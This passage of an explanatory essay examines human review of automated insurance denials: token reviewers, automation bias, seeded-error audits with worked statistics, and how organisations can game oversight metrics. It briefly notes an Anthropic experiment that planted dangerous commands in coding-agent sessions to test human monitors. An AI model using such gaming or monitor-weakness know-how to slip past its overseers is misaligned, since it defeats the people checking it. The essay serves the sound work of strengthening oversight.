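An insurer could comply with most of these laws and still employ a clerk who catches hardly any wrong denials. Its managers could then improve the clerk's job, remove the clerk or stop using the software. Their choice depends partly on whether an ineffective reviewer does harm.

### Whether a token reviewer is worse than none

Green (2021) reviewed 41 oversight policies and argued that token reviewers can do harm. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. People mostly do this checking badly, but the policies seem to deal with the danger, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid accountability for the results.

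Suppose the insurer's staff, working by hand, get 40 of every 1,000 suspected duplicates wrong, while the software alone gets 100 wrong. The board would reject the software on those figures, but managers promise a reviewer who will catch 70 of the 100 mistakes, so the board expects 30 and approves the purchase. If the reviewer actually catches five, patients face 95 mistakes instead of 40.

If the insurer would have used the software anyway, the same reviewer helps patients slightly by reducing mistakes from 100 to 95. A token reviewer therefore does the most harm when a poor system is approved only because human review was promised.

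That promise may also reassure the public. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more if they were told a human was in the loop. A patient who believes a clerk checked the denial may see less reason to appeal.

Reviewers can suffer too. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares some of them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who has little control over a system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

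One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators judged its level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Within about two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Yet managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and chosen not to shut the reactor down.

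Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to judging their actions without considering the conditions others had created. The argument relies on heavily publicized accidents, so it doesn't establish how often companies blame an ordinary claims clerk. Sometimes the person also deserves part of the blame. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was watching a television show, but investigators also faulted Uber for doing too little to ensure that the driver paid attention.

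Some reviewers who look weak on paper do catch errors, which is a good reply to the view that token reviewers are worse than none. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software shows staff on a child welfare hotline a risk score for each report. A technical fault made some scores wrong. According to a study that Green cites, staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller, so they had evidence besides the score.

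People may value talking to a person who cannot change the decision, but an insurer can offer a phone call without claiming that the employee on the phone reviewed the denial. A better reason to keep a weak review role is that the organisation can strengthen it, whereas removing the reviewers means losing staff who know how to handle cases by hand.

In the meantime, the organisation should not assume that its reviewers will catch the system's errors. The EDPS proposes that where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it operated on its own. The insurer's board would then have based its decision on all 100 mistakes until someone showed that the reviewer caught some of them.

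### Measures to strengthen the role

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need "fitting intentions" as well as the means, information and authority that the clerk lacked in the knee case. This means they must want to reduce the risks to the people affected. A clerk with plenty of time, evidence and authority may still care more about the insurer's money than about the patient.

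The table lists measures that could help an organisation meet these conditions.

| Measure | What the insurer would do | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose which cases need a person | Send clerks the denials most likely to be wrong, plus some at random | German banks do something similar, but without a count of the errors caught |
| Independent evidence | Show both sets of surgical notes | Some support from Allegheny County and from experiments |
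| A first judgement | Have clerks decide before they see the software's answer | Experiments conflict |
| A separate second opinion | Have another clerk judge the claim without seeing the software's answer | Better accuracy overall in simulations, but fewer of the AI's errors caught |
| Training on failures | Have clerks practise on denials that the software got wrong | Research on industrial control found less automation bias |
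| Equal effort | Ask for the same clicks and reasons whether the clerk approves or refuses | Mainly a proposal |
| A limited caseload | Give each clerk 110 denials a day instead of 400 | Aviation research links time pressure to automation bias, but sets no safe limit |
| Protection for dissent | Drop targets for agreement, and audit approvals as closely as overrides | Case studies describe the harm from pressure, but the remedy is a proposal |
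| An alternative for the patient | Hold the bill until a person has read the appeal | Some organisations offer alternatives, but their effect on errors is unclear |

Even experienced people need help to change from doing a job to checking it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 people with grading experience 82 student answers that an AI system had marked. The participants had 20 minutes to check the marks, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading each answer themselves and comparing their mark with the system's, then realised they could not check everything this way. Many found the work frustrating.

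The participants then split into four groups and designed better screens on paper. All the groups' designs sorted the answers in some way so that reviewers could concentrate on the important ones, such as borderline fails or answers the AI had marked with low confidence.

This could help a clerk who receives 400 recommended denials a day but has time to check only 110. If 40 of the denials are wrong, a random 110 would include about 11 of the errors, while the 110 with the lowest confidence scores might include 25. The other 15 would be errors to which the software assigned high confidence, as it may have done with the knee claim, and no clerk would see them. The insurer should therefore reserve part of each day for random cases, which contain fewer errors but can reveal that the software's confidence is misplaced.

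Two groups left out the button for accepting each mark. This stops reviewers from pressing "accept" 82 times, but it means a mark stands unless somebody changes it. It also removes a record of which answers anyone considered. For an insurance claim, two equally prominent buttons for "pay" and "deny", with neither selected in advance, would probably be safer. Some organisations make reviewers justify only their overrides, and Green notes that the effect of such rules still needs evaluation.

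The workshops offer ideas, but they don't show that the new screens would catch more errors. They do suggest that what reviewers look for matters. One participant felt bad about taking points away from students, while another, who looked for students the AI had wrongly failed, had a better experience. The EDPS suggests telling reviewers which kind of error does more harm, so an insurer could tell its clerks to look first for patients it is about to wrongly refuse.

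An explanation from the software is a poor substitute for independent evidence. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. The clinicians chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that relying on AI can also erode the skills people need to check it. This is a reason to have clerks decide some claims unaided, even though the experiments had mixed results on whether judging first prevents errors.

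### Pressure from the organisation

Managers can undermine even a well-designed human role. At the Polish job centres where counsellors changed fewer than one result in 100, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, according to the EDPS. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many processed them without a proper review. NaviHealth's targets for nH Predict put similar pressure on its case managers.

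Removing such targets may not be enough. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from one that wasn't. The EDPS reports that participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An insurer that wants its clerks to protect patients would have to make protecting patients an explicit part of the job and judge their work by it.

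The EU AI Act's duty on automation bias falls mainly on developers. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this focus does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

A clerk who catches every wrong denial still can't repair the software. Gaube and colleagues' framework divides oversight among people who correct single outputs, people who look for patterns across many cases and change the system, and people who enforce the organisation's legal duties. At the insurer, a clerk would reverse the knee denial and report it. An engineer would then discover that the software ignores which knee a bill is for, and a compliance officer could insist on a repair. Somebody also needs the power to suspend the software until it is repaired. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US federal agencies,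 argues that an agency should decide who has that power before it starts using a system.

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template for recording who does each job and with what information and authority. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that the two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. An organisation would benefit from learning this before anything goes wrong, but the trial did not measure whether the template helps people catch more errors.

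### Testing whether reviewers catch errors

No standard test of human oversight exists yet, and the EDPS urgently calls for one. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) considers methods that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist might ask whether the clerk has had training and has an override button. It is cheap, but someone has to examine how clerks handle wrong denials to find out whether they catch them.

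One way to test the human role is to use *seeded errors*, which are known wrong outputs placed among real cases. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional dangerous items to X-ray images at unpredictable times. Screeners learn immediately whether they found them. The EDPS presents this as a way to keep people alert when real threats are rare, though it gives no figures on how well it works. Anthropic used the same principle in its experiment with coding agents, inserting a dangerous command into each session.

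Suppose the insurer's clerks receive 10,000 recommended denials in a month, approve 9,600 and override 400. An outside auditor adds 50 wrong denials, modelled on mistakes the software has made before, and makes sure that none of them reaches a patient. The clerks override 15 of the 50, a hit rate of 30 per cent. For a share p in a random sample of n cases, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

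1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error here is 13 percentage points, so the clerks probably catch between 17 and 43 per cent of such errors. Seeding 200 errors would halve the margin, but the clerks would be more likely to notice the test.

Real errors may be harder to spot than seeded ones, so the auditor also checks ordinary decisions. Once the deadline for appeals has passed, the auditor picks 300 of the 9,600 approved denials at random and mixes them with the 400 overrides. Experienced assessors read the full files without knowing what the software or the clerk decided. They find that 24 of the 300 approved denials, or 8 per cent, were wrong, and agree with 300 of the 400 overrides.

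If 8 per cent of the approved denials were wrong, the clerks missed 768 errors. They caught 300, so their hit rate on real errors was 300 / (300 + 768), or 28 per cent. Allowing for the margin of error in the 8 per cent, the hit rate was probably between 22 and 39 per cent, which fits the result from the seeded errors. The clerks also overrode about 1 per cent of the correct denials, which gives a d' of about 1.7. They were far better than chance at telling wrong denials from correct ones, but they still let most of the wrong ones through.

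The insurer could truthfully report that its clerks override 4 per cent of denials and that three in four of those overrides are right. Nobody could tell from those figures that the clerks let through more than seven in ten wrong denials.

The assessors will also make mistakes. If they misjudged 3 per cent of the correct denials, eight or nine of the 24 apparent errors would be their own. The auditor could have two assessors read each file separately and then discuss any disagreement.

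Time logs can help explain the missed errors. Suppose they show that the clerks opened the surgical notes for 16 of the 50 seeded errors and caught 14 of those, but only one of the 34 whose notes they didn't open. The clerks can evidently recognise a wrong denial when they read the file, so the insurer should give them more time before it pays for more training. But it shouldn't expect them to catch 14 of every 16 errors, since they may have opened the files that already looked suspicious.

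The auditor then traces what happened to the 24 wrongly denied patients. Suppose 22 received a letter, nine of the letters gave the actual reason, three patients appealed and two were paid. Appeals corrected about 8 per cent of the errors that the clerks had missed, although with so few patients the true share could plausibly be from 1 to 27 per cent. At 8 per cent, clerks and appeals together corrected 364 of the 1,068 wrong denials, or 34 per cent. The insurer now owes money to the 22 patients in the sample who were not paid, and has good reason to look for nearly 700 more.

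A random sample can miss problems that affect a small group. If 5 per cent of patients need an interpreter, only about 15 of the 300 approved denials would be theirs. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with closer scrutiny of high-risk and uncertain cases. It also warns that sampling usually finds harm only after it has happened.

### Gaming the test

An organisation or its reviewers can make any of these measures look better without catching more errors.

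| Measure | How to game it | Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeded errors | Plant obvious errors, or warn the clerks | Have an outsider model them on real mistakes and vary them |
| Share of overrides that were right | Override only the plainest mistakes, or let the clerks' own manager judge | Check a sample of approvals too, using assessors from outside |
| Time logs | Leave files open without reading them | Compare the times with results on seeded errors |
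| Blind re-review | Give assessors the same thin file the clerk saw | Require the full file, and mix approvals with overrides |
| Tracking affected people | Count letters sent instead of problems solved, or settle the sampled cases early | Count the wrongly denied people who got a remedy, and choose the sample afterwards |

A raw override rate is particularly easy to manipulate. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. If a regulator asked for a lower figure, officers could comply by changing ratings arbitrarily, and a victim whose rating they lowered might lose protection. Employers could game Colorado's evidence rule in the same way.

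Managers might also use the test to punish individual clerks, which would create another moral crumple zone. If ten clerks share the 50 seeded errors, each sees five. At a hit rate of 30 per cent, the margin of error for one clerk is about 40 percentage points, so the result is almost useless for judging that clerk. The combined result is much better evidence about the conditions all ten work under.

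### Who has to prove that oversight works

The insurer has little reason to run such an audit unless somebody requires it. Green proposes that government agencies, before adopting an algorithm, should have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Under a similar rule, the insurer's managers, who promised that a reviewer would catch 70 errors in 100, would have had to show this in a trial before the board relied on it.

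This addresses the danger that a promise of oversight gets a bad system approved. Green also distinguishes decisions that agencies could automate, those that people and software could share, and those for which agencies should not use an algorithm at all. But reviewers may be more careful in a trial than after a year in the job, just as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands more often early in a session than later, so an agency would have to repeat its tests. Public review could also become a formality, and if the new system is better than the old one, people continue to suffer the old errors while they wait.

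Laux proposes a different approach, *institutionalised distrust*. The idea comes from democratic theory, which holds that people can reasonably trust a government partly because its institutions are designed on the assumption that officials may fail. Laux applies this to the people who oversee AI. Organisations would have to justify their systems, rotate overseers or limit their terms, have several people share decisions, and give each overseeing body a narrow remit. People could challenge the oversight in court, and organisations would have to disclose how the oversight works and whether it is more than symbolic.

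These principles apply to auditors as well as clerks. Laux warns that both may lack competence or have bad incentives. For example, an auditor who hopes the insurer will renew their contract has a reason to be lenient. A fixed term would reduce that incentive. Laux offers the principles mainly for public institutions and says they can't guarantee that AI systems will be free of risk. Sharing decisions helps less if everyone involved has the same loyalty to the company, as the Joint Research Centre's experiments suggest they might.

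Independent audits can measure a problem that reviewers inside the company may not notice, but they take a lot of work. At half an hour per file, the insurer's audit of 700 files would take 350 hours, while clerks who clear 400 denials in an eight-hour day spend only 200 hours on all 10,000. The insurer could reasonably run a full audit once a year and seed errors more often. The auditor's findings also need consequences, such as a rule that suspends automated denials if the hit rate is too low.

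Another option is to let the software decide alone and give people strong rights of appeal. This is at least honest, and no clerk takes the blame. Human authority doesn't always make a system safer. Laux notes that some aircraft manufacturers let flight software override the pilot to prevent human error. But if the insurer removed its clerks, all 1,068 wrong denials would go out, and appeals at the present rate would correct only about 89 of them. Appeals would have to correct about four times that share to match what clerks and appeals achieve together. The insurer could improve appeals by having the clerks read them, giving the real reason in every letter, and holding the bill until it has decided each appeal.

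For some systems, no form of oversight is good enough. The EDPS argues that organisations should reject fundamentally flawed systems, and gives emotion recognition in recruitment as an example. A recruiter can hardly correct an emotion score if there is no sound way to produce one.

Other systems may be worth using only for some decisions. If the insurer's staff decided 10,000 cases by hand and got 4 per cent wrong, as in the board's figures, they would make about 400 mistakes. With the software, the clerks and the appeals process, about 700 patients are still wrongly denied. Until the insurer can reduce that number, it should go back to deciding suspected duplicates by hand, but it could keep using the software to pay claims that raise no suspicion.
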